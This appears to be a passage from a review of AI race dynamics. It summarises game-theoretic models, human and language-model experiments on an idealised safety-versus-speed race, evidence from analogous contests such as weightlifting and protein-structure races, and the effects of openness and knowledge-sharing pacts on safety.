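A promise to hold back is of little use when laboratories can't respond to one another. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that are level in the race and set their research shares only once. They finish the dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

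A voluntary pledge to follow that rule would fail, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. If one laboratory held back, its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Most of the pressure to speed up comes from the contest for customers. If speed had no effect on who won that contest, the laboratories would take 55 months on their own, at a risk of 12 percent.

Gan treats these laboratories as level, but the formulas also show the effect of a head start. When all three are level, arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.5 percent by improving its chance of winning. If one laboratory is due to arrive a year before the other two, arriving a month earlier raises the leader's expected payoff by about 2.1 percent and each rival's by 2.3 percent. Being level increases the pressure to hurry only slightly, because a year's lead in this market still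 leaves the leader with just a 55 percent chance of winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a harsher race between two equal players that are ready to deploy AGI, where the size of a disaster doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and the winner takes everything. Going first is better than going second if a safe AGI is worth more than 1.25. But if a disaster costs 10, deploying loses value on average unless a safe AGI is worth more than 3.75.

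*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the upper end rises to 26.25 and the lower end stays at 1.25. The larger loss makes deployment less worthwhile without making either player more willing to wait.

Sharing the prize does make the players more patient. With a disaster cost of 10, guaranteeing 40 percent of the prize to the player that goes second would eliminate the range, and neither player would deploy until a safe AGI was worth at least 6.25. A player becomes less patient if it expects its rival's AGI to be more dangerous than its own, because it then has an extra reason to go first, and this reason grows with the cost of a disaster. Both players may believe that the other's AGI is the more dangerous one.

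The players are always level, so the model can't directly show the effect of a gap between them. But a leader whose rival wasn't yet able to deploy could wait without being beaten. It could then compare deploying now with deploying later, and the harm from a disaster would affect its choice.

The size of the disaster matters in the pacing model for a similar reason. A firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too, so its restraint reduces the danger. In the preemption model, a player expects its rival to deploy regardless, so holding back affects only who deploys first.

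## A race game played by simulated populations, people and language models

Most of the race models so far assume that developers work out their best response to one another. In another group, teams copy whoever is doing well. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three colleagues introduced one such game in 2019, in *To regulate or not*. Han later helped test versions of it on people and on language models.

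### When unsafe teams take over

Two teams race to complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe team pays a small cost in each round. An unsafe team avoids the cost and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast. The teams share the market's earnings in each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they split equally if they tie. Unsafe development can cause a setback that wipes out everything the team has earned. A team that is unsafe half the time runs half the risk of one that is always unsafe.

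Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last choice. In a simulated population of 100 teams, a team occasionally compares its earnings with another's. The more its earnings trail the other team's, the more likely it is to adopt that team's strategy.

Suppose the race is short, so that the prize is worth far more than the market's earnings, and a team that always chooses the unsafe option has a 60 percent risk of a setback. The table shows a team's average payoff per round, on a scale where winning outright at the safe speed scores 100.

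| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team safe | 50 | 0 |
| Team unsafe | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe team finishes 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and earns 150 per round for beating it, but it keeps these winnings only 40 percent of the time. If half the population is unsafe, unsafe teams average 45 and safe teams 25, so unsafe development spreads. Once every team is unsafe, each earns 30, compared with 50 if all were safe. Teams that copy their rival do no better in a short race, because one unsafe round at the start puts the rival permanently ahead.

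If an unsafe team is s times as fast and its setback risk is p, teams would earn more by all being safe when

p > 1 − 1/s,

but imitation favours safe development only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the teams all end up worse off by copying one another. Below 33 percent, unsafe development takes over and also raises the teams' average earnings, so *To regulate or not* advises against restricting it. But that average does not include harm to anyone outside the teams.

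Small speed advantages matter a great deal in this model because, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, luck plays no part in who finishes first. If skipping precautions made a team only 1 percent faster, unsafe development would still take over at any setback risk below about 67 percent. With five teams and s back at 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

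In an extension, an unsafe team's setback also destroys its safe rival's earnings. This doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because the safe team has already lost the prize and has almost nothing else to lose. In the other models' terms, its enmity is close to 1.

When a race lasts a million rounds, the prize hardly matters and safe or copying teams usually dominate. In the main example without monitoring, copying beats unsafe development once the setback risk exceeds 25 percent, although teams would earn more if they were all unsafe until the risk reaches 50 percent. *To regulate or not* therefore suggests encouraging some risk-taking in long races. This advice depends partly on the formulas' generous assumption that a copier faces no setback risk from the unsafe rounds it plays in reply to an unsafe rival.

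Later studies added ways of changing the teams' behaviour. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), teams can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down. This generally reduces unsafe behaviour, but very effective punishment also stops risk-taking that would have benefited the whole population. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), teams can either act independently or make a binding promise to be safe, and only those that break the promise face sanctions. This produces good outcomes in every version of the short race.

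None of the strategies in the original game depends on who is ahead. Teams start level, and a gap opens only if one is unsafe while the other is safe. So the model can show how tempting it is to break a tie, but not whether a team with a long lead would be more careful.

### Unequal connections between developers

In the original game, any team can race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the teams in networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. Arranging the teams in a grid, with four neighbours each, changed very little. Unsafe development became much less common in short races when a few teams, called hubs, had many links and most teams had only a few.

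A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the setback risk is 50 percent and a hub races against 20 neighbours. On the scale in the table above, an unsafe hub earns 1,500 from safe neighbours, but they soon copy it and its earnings fall to 750. A safe hub's earnings instead rise to 1,000 when its neighbours copy it.

The benefit of unequal connections disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each team's earnings by its number of links. The benefit may therefore apply to a company whose profits grow with the number of markets it competes in, but probably not to one that has to spread fixed resources across its markets.

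Making the best-connected teams always safe reduces unsafe development further, because other teams follow them. In long races, one such team in a population of about a thousand was usually enough to make every team develop safely, even when the teams would have earned more by taking risks. Teams in these networks differ in how many rivals they have, but none gets a head start, so the results don't show whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

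### The game with human players

Domingos and Han had people play a version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each player representing a company. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

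An unsafe choice also earned a player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The player who had gone further at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version, and applied only to a winner that had been unsafe in every round. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

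These rules give tied players a strong reason to pull ahead. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses safely, a player who does the same gets 59 points. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, because one unsafe choice in nine carries a risk of only 10 percent.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players made unsafe choices 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent.

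Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later, and players in it were unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics. About 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

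The results about rivals and position come from exploratory analyses, which Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just played safe, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe choice is about 0.6, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

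Some of this apparent reaction may reflect lasting differences between pairs, since two players in a reckless pair both tend to be unsafe in any round. In a regression that allows for these differences, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

### Being ahead, behind or level

The experiment's title suggests that players who fell behind became less safe. The main analysis supports this only when both players had been safe in the previous round. In that case, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first-round action, it is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

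The next table uses the coefficients from the version with that control. It shows how likely a player would be to make an unsafe choice if the chance for a level player were 50 percent.

| Previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Players who had just made an unsafe choice were more likely to make another if they were ahead than if they were behind. The effect of position differs significantly between the first and third rows (p = 0.011). When the analysis ignores how position interacts with the previous round's choices, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the association is not statistically significant.

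A likely reason is that players got ahead by being unsafe. Everyone started level, and only an unsafe choice could put a player ahead, so many of the players who were ahead had taken risks throughout. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader is ahead because it is more capable. The experimenters didn't assign leads at random, so the data can't be used to separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of the habits that put a player there.

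The rules may also explain why players who were behind took more risks after mutual safe play. A player who cannot catch up gains 1.4 points from each unsafe choice and faces no risk, because losers keep their earnings. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each unsafe choice adds almost 7 percentage points to the leader's chance of losing more than 100 points. These incentives could produce the same behavior even if players had no fear of falling behind.

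There is no sign that people were especially reckless when they were tied. Domingos and Han plot unsafe play against position but don't give a rate for tied players. The coefficients of their regression with pair differences imply a rate of roughly 60 percent when both players have just made the same choice, close to the average of 58 percent across all positions. But the regressions assume that each step of lead has the same effect, which would hide a peak in unsafe play among tied players or among those a moderate distance behind.

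Unlike the disaster in most AI race models, the setback harmed only the player who took the risk, so a trailing player could gamble without endangering a careful leader. The stakes were also very small. Participants received £2 for about twenty minutes, plus at most £5, so even at a 90 percent risk of a setback they could lose only a few pounds. Older laboratory tournaments also found more risk-taking among people with little chance of winning, but few of them used a race in which risky choices gave faster progress.

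A direct test of closeness would give randomly chosen players head starts of different lengths and let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. The present experiment gives better evidence that people respond to their rivals' behavior than that they respond to the size of the gap between them.

Domingos and Han also compared the players with a simulated population that learns by imitation. Pham and colleagues, who rebuilt this model, report that it predicts 99 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 2 percent at a maximum risk of 90 percent under standard settings. Real players' behaviour changed far less with risk. The model comes closest to their behaviour when imitation is nearly random. With the best-fitting settings, when a simulated player compares itself with one that earned 50 points more, it copies that player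 only 62 percent of the time.

### The game with language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported on language models playing the same game. Their main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of maximum risk. This gave 60 sequences of choices per model, which the researchers compared with 340 from the human players.

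The following table gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds. It also shows how much the rival's last choice and the gap contributed to a statistical model's predictions of each group's later choices. The player's own last choice, the maximum risk and the round number account for the rest. These contributions measure how useful each factor was for prediction and don't show that any factor caused a choice.

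| Players | Unsafe choices | Weight of rival's last choice | Weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last choice did little to predict its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 followed its rival's choices about as closely as people did, but was unsafe less than half as often. That measure of following is misleading for Claude Opus 5, which was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies of the model behaved this way, so the rival's last choice only indicated which version of the game they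 were playing.

Most of the models for which Pham and colleagues give detailed figures responded to risk differently from people. Gemini 3 Flash acted unsafely every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 12 to 15 percent of the time at all three risk levels.

People also differed from one another much more than the models did. Grouping similar sequences of choices produced eleven patterns, all of which occurred among people. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences. Copies of one model would therefore be a poor substitute for a varied group of people, even if the two groups' averages matched.

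Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the language models' prompts, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-taking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time and updated it correctly after a move only 22 percent of the time. A model that can't track who is ahead can't respond sensibly to the gap. Presenting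 the same game through a different story also changed that model's rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues looked more closely at position in races with three to five players. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent of the time when it was last. With a description that favoured risk, those rates were 63 percent and 50 percent. The researchers suspect that the higher rate among leaders arose because unsafe players had moved into the lead, as probably happened in the human experiment. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano, which was unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time without a description. These figures all count players tied for first as leaders, so they can't show whether a model behaves differently when tied than when ahead.

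## Risk-taking and quality in other races

Other contests have much higher stakes than the AI race experiment. Weightlifters, racing drivers, fund managers and scientists compete for medals, money and careers, and their records show when they took risks or hurried. Some of this evidence is about the gap between rivals, and some is about the number of rivals or the size of the prize.

### Being behind

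Contest theory predicts that a contestant who is behind will gamble and one who is ahead will play safe. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, show that this also depends on whether the two contestants' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. They had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and measured closeness by the size of one player's lead.

Suppose the leader is one unit ahead, and the risky strategy changes a player's position by a random amount that follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only the laggard gambles, it wins 16 percent of the time. If both gamble and their results are unrelated, the laggard wins 24 percent of the time, so the leader does better by playing safe. But if their results have a correlation of 0.9, the laggard wins only about 1 percent of the time, because a result that helps the laggard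 nearly always helps the leader too. Above a correlation of 0.5, the leader does better by copying the laggard's gamble. AI developers could face this situation if both were considering the same untested method. The participants mostly behaved as the model predicted, though they risked only their own results in a simple two-person game.

Weightlifting provides similar evidence with much higher stakes. Each lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts and announces the weight before each attempt. Only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts, so choosing a heavier weight can raise the score but makes failure more likely. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied more than 3,700 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Because a lifter's rank changes a lot during a competition,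 the researchers could compare the same person's choices at different ranks on the same day.

Lifters took the most risk in sixth place, where they announced at least 1.8 kg more than when they were leading. The average increase from one attempt to the next is about 3 kg. The effect shrank below sixth place and disappeared below seventeenth. A simpler estimation method gives the same pattern, but with a peak of only 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so even an extra 1.8 kg lowers it by only about 2 points.

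This pattern fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which distant laggards stop gambling, better than Cabral and Anderson's, in which they don't.

Rank is only a rough measure of the gap, since sixth place may be 2 kg or 20 kg behind the leader. Genakos and Pagliero also looked at each lifter's distance from the athletes ranked just above and just below. Lifters who were close to the one above and far ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than those who were close to both. Lifters who were far behind the one above and close to the one below announced 1.2 kg less. But lifters were close to both neighbours in 90 percent of cases, so the data contain few wide gaps.

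Fund managers compete to finish the year near the top of the rankings, which helps them attract new investors. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s, by Brown, Harlow and Starks and by Chevalier and Ellison, which found that funds with relatively poor results by mid-year had more volatile returns afterwards. This suggests that managers who were behind took more risk to catch up, but the finding may depend on how researchers measure volatility. Jeffrey Busse later repeated the comparison with daily instead of monthly returns and did not find the pattern.

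Fund managers may also gamble before anyone has fallen behind, because a good average result is not enough to beat a large field. In the model in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024), every manager with several competitors starts by taking as much risk as possible, and any exceptions come only in the final period.

Other evidence goes against the prediction. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examines professional teams that met in two stages, often with one side ahead after the first. In theory, the trailing team should have taken more risk in the second stage because it had nothing to lose. The data did not support this, nor did they show that leaders tried harder or sabotaged their rivals.

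A dominant rival might also make people try less. *Quitters Never Win*, a 2011 study by the economist Jennifer Brown, is the best-known evidence for this discouragement effect. It compared golf tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When Woods played, other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. But scores measure performance rather than effort, and Woods chose which tournaments to enter. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman later re-examined the evidence and disputed the effect.

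The weightlifters don't show discouragement either. For a given weight, a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same lifter in first place. Genakos and Pagliero suggest that leaders perform worse because they are under more pressure.

### Close pursuers and larger fields

A leader in an AI race has to worry about being overtaken by the developer just behind it. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) studied drivers facing a similar threat in NASCAR, the American stock car series, from 1990 to 2003. For each driver, the researchers counted the lower-ranked drivers close enough to overtake them in the standings. Drivers crashed more often when this number was higher. The number of rivals just above them, whom they might have overtaken, had a weaker effect.

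This is some of the best evidence outside AI that a narrow lead makes the person ahead less careful. But drivers with similar records may also spend more time near each other on the track, which could cause extra crashes even if nobody chose to take more risk. The measure also combines the gap with the number of rivals, because a driver can have more pursuers when the same rivals get closer or when new ones arrive.

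The weightlifters with a rival close below and nobody close above instead became more cautious. This may be because a lifter who attempts too heavy a weight gains nothing from the attempt and may fall behind, whereas a driver who slows down to be safe lets the pursuer pass. AI developers are more like the drivers if customers or governments reward whoever has the most capable system, because extra safety tests don't stop a rival from catching up.

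Greve describes research on Formula One that found that drivers of similar age collide especially often if they also have similar status. The effect is stronger near the top of the standings and near the end of the season. This evidence fits models in which equals take more risks as the contest nears its end, although drivers of similar status are not necessarily close together in a particular race.

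Risk-taking can also depend on who the rival is. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) used play-by-play records from the National Football League and found that teams took more risks against traditional rivals than against other opponents. A laboratory experiment with face-to-face competition found the same effect and linked it to physical arousal and a stronger focus on possible gains. Rivalry resembles enmity in the race models, but enmity in those models affects risk-taking through a calculation about payoffs. Arousal could make people take risks that such a calculation would rule out.

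People also take risks that are against their own interests. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes tournaments in which the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took even more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants or when they no longer saw what each round's winner had chosen.

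This result supports the models in which a larger field is more dangerous, but for a different reason. In those models, cutting precautions helps a developer win, whereas taking risks didn't help in this experiment. People may instead have been copying risk-takers who won by luck, much as the simulated teams in Han's race game copy one another, and a larger field is more likely to include such a winner.

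### The size and shape of the prize

*Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016) varied the proportion of winners in a laboratory tournament and found that people took more risk when fewer could win. Weightlifters responded to a similar cutoff, since only the top three places earn medals. Lifters in fourth place announced weights about 0.24 kg heavier than lifters in third, a difference exceeded only by the one between first and second place.

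These results suggest that an AI market in which one firm takes nearly all the profit would encourage more risk-taking than one in which several firms can profit, even if the gaps between the firms were the same. In both studies, contestants again mainly risked their own results, so neither study shows whether people would also take risks with everyone's safety.

### Cutting quality to be first

The closest match to the AI question is the race among scientists to work out the shapes of proteins. To do this, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the data. Better crystals and more careful fitting take longer but give a more accurate structure. Scientists upload their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

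Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to study about 20,000 newly solved structures. The archive provides objective measures of quality, including how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. They combined these measures into one index and also measured how long each team took to upload a structure after collecting its X-ray data.

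Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both were working on the same or nearly the same protein and the slower team uploaded its structure before the archive released the faster team's. About 8 percent of structures from universities and companies were in such a race. But scientists often don't know whether they have a rival, and may rush because they fear one. So Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They used facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

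Potential matters in their model because it attracts competitors, and a likely rival makes a scientist hurry. A bigger prize alone does not, because it increases the reward for careful and hasty work in the same proportion. Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein and is equally likely to have started at any time from a year before the scientist to a year after. Each extra month of work then raises the chance of coming second by about 4 percentage points, or by about 17 points if the rival must have started within three months of the scientist. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that any rival exists, these figures fall to 0.4 and 1.7 points.

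The next table compares proteins of high potential (90th percentile) with those of low potential (10th percentile), then gives two more direct measures of competition. Quality is in standard deviations, a unit based on how much structures normally differ. The figures come from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| High and low potential | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
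| High and low potential, same lead scientist | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.49 |
| High and low potential, beyond the difference among less competitive groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 |
| Human and other proteins, if competition explains the difference | 2 months | 0.23 |
| Proteins in an actual race and others | 5.1 months | 0.02 (not significant) |

High-potential proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race, and scientists finished them sooner and with lower quality. When Hill and Stein compared proteins of similar size and complexity, the loss of quality shrank by only about a tenth, which suggests that it isn't mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The same lead scientist also did worse work on high-potential proteins than on others, so the loss probably isn't just a result of careless scientists choosing important proteins.

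The third row uses structural genomics groups, which had less reason to race. Governments funded them to solve a wide range of proteins, and they published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but by much less than among university and company scientists. If important proteins are harder to solve in some way that the other measures miss, that difficulty should affect both kinds of scientist. The extra loss of quality among university and company scientists, 0.39 standard deviations, is therefore better evidence of an effect of competition. The true effect may be larger, because the structural genomics groups probably cared a little about being first too.

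Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned slightly fewer checks, lowering an index of care by 3.4 percent. Plans to repeat the main experiment or run additional ones fell by 5 to 10 percent. A larger survey of more than 8,000 researchers found similar effects in most other fields. But fewer than one in ten of the scientists they contacted completed the survey, and people may not do what they say they would.

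The main weakness is in the table's last row, where teams that were actually in a race finished five months sooner but produced structures that were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that an actual race is a poor measure of the threat scientists felt, since many rushed to beat rivals that didn't exist and others didn't know they had a rival. This is plausible, but it would also weaken the measured effect on time, which is still large. Taken literally, their estimate from human proteins would imply that a race that is certain to happen lowers quality by about seven standard deviations, but they warn that such an extreme comparison lies far outside their data. The evidence that competition saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much it lowers quality.

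The study supports the idea that competitors give up quality for speed, but it can't show how their behaviour changes with the gap between them, because scientists in the model don't know who is ahead. They resemble the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The data mainly show what happens when a scientist who might otherwise have worked alone probably has a rival. They don't settle the disagreement between race models about what happens when a race grows beyond two competitors.

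Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientific teams that came second in a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their work, although they received less attention. Scientists therefore seem to rush even when second place is worth a good deal. If AI developers respond the same way, a market that rewards several firms might reduce corner-cutting without ending it.

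Firms can also compete by being less strict. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a 2013 study by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues, covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. This supports models in which adding competitors lowers standards, but the garages' customers wanted lenient tests, and the law limited price competition. Customers who suffer from an AI system's mistakes would have more reason to choose a careful firm.

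### Who bears the harm

None of these contests can end in a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone, including the winner. A failed lift hurts the lifter, and a bad bet hurts a fund and its investors. A lenient emissions test harms people who breathe the air, but the garage keeps its fee. A collision between racing drivers comes closest because it can put both out of the race, but another driver still wins.

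Poor protein structures can cause real harm, since about a third of the structures from universities and companies were not sharp enough for designing drugs. But other scientists can fix a poor structure by solving the protein again, which would not be possible with an AI catastrophe. Hill and Stein find that later work eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, and they estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

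This difference matters less when enmity is high. At maximum enmity, a developer has no more reason to let a careful rival win than a scientist has to let a careful competitor publish first. At low enmity, a developer does have a reason, because it loses little if the rival succeeds safely. Contests without a shared disaster are therefore a better guide to developers that hate losing than to developers that mainly fear a catastrophe.

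## Whether openness about methods levels the field

AI developers differ in their algorithms, data and computing power. Bostrom argues that if openness gives them all the same algorithms, they will differ only in data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the lead. The leader would then have less time to pause for safety work and be less able to accept a slower but safer system. Bostrom adds that a large enough group of close competitors would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

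Openness about methods removes only the part of a lead that comes from keeping them secret. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and enmity is 0.5. Dividing the lead by enmity (s = Δ/e) shows that it can spend up to eight months on precautions. If three of the four months come from secret methods, publishing them cuts the lead to one month and the time for precautions to two. If three months come from extra computing power and only one from secret methods, publishing the methods leaves a three-month lead and up to six months for precautions.

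Bostrom also gives reasons why openness might not reduce the leader's margin this much. Copying a published idea takes time, so whoever thought of it keeps a temporary advantage. Ideas published long before the final stage of a race would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could be open early and secretive later. Developers that expect to share in a rival's success also have less reason to rush, but a developer that plans to become secretive later can't do much to reassure its rivals that it will share.

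### What each kind of openness changes

Developers can share safety techniques, test results and profits as well as methods. The table applies s = Δ/e to a leader that is three weeks ahead and would need twelve weeks for full precautions, with an enmity of 0.5. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| What developers share | Assumed effect | Precautions the leader takes | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
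| Nothing | None | 6 of 12 weeks | 50% |
| Methods | The lead falls to 1 week | 2 of 12 weeks | 83% |
| Safety techniques | Full precautions take 8 weeks | 6 of 8 weeks | 25% |
| The benefits of winning | Enmity falls to 0.3 | 10 of 12 weeks | 17% |
| All of these | All three changes | 3.3 of 8 weeks | 58% |

Sharing everything makes this race slightly more dangerous than sharing nothing, but sharing only safety techniques or benefits would make it much safer. Publishing methods could also bring in a newcomer, and a newcomer within a week of the leader has the same effect as the old rival being that close.

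Publishing test scores changes what rivals know about the numbers in the table, but not the numbers themselves. In the models with luck, this knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how decisive the race is.

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Stafford and colleagues are less sure, because a small improvement in safety can persuade states to deploy a technology they had been holding back. They suggest researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a powerful technology much less risky. Another option is to work on the safety of a weaker version, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one.

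Stafford and colleagues also consider a world in which hacking becomes so effective that great powers can't keep secrets from each other. A hostile laggard that would otherwise have gambled could catch up and become more careful. But leaks could also give a distant laggard something dangerous to deploy when it previously had nothing. They could move it to one level behind the leader, the most dangerous position in the paper's high-enmity example, without ever letting it catch up. Stafford and colleagues expect a state with a temporary advantage to hurry to use it before others copy it.

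A thief or a reader also gains more from some kinds of secret than from others. Stafford and colleagues point out that someone who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and a factory, while stealing a cyberweapon's code provides the weapon itself. AI methods are more like the physical weapon's design, because using them takes chips, data and a training run. A model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, are more like the cyberweapon, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it again.

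### Sharing in return for restraint

Publishing gives knowledge to every rival without requiring anything in return. In the pact Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares knowledge only with a laggard that stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself and wins the race.

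The laggard gains because it receives a steady supply of discoveries without paying for research. Both sides face a lower risk of accidents, since only the leader tries out new technology and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested.

In the example in which both sides accept the pact only at a gap of two discoveries, the loser of the race loses 4 in every later period, compared with a research cost of 1 per period. If the loser loses only 1 per period, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier to reach, although they make racers less careful in most of the other models. If accidents are damaging enough, the leader will also keep sharing with a laggard that has almost no chance of catching up, to stop the laggard from causing one.

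A leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but a laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind. Once it is too far back to threaten the leader, the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the money from the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. (With other numbers, only payments work.)

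Stafford and Trager also test whether the pact can survive without inspections. A laggard that can research in secret may still choose not to if the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. This deal could still collapse through bad luck. If the leader finds nothing new for a long time, it may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

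Their historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Other causes, including security guarantees from allies, also helped keep that number low. The evidence on sharing civilian technology is mixed. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

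An AI leader that has already published its methods has less to offer in such a deal. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without revealing how it works. But distillation weakens the distinction between sharing access and sharing the technology itself, because a laggard with access to a model can train its own on that model's answers.

### How wide the gaps are

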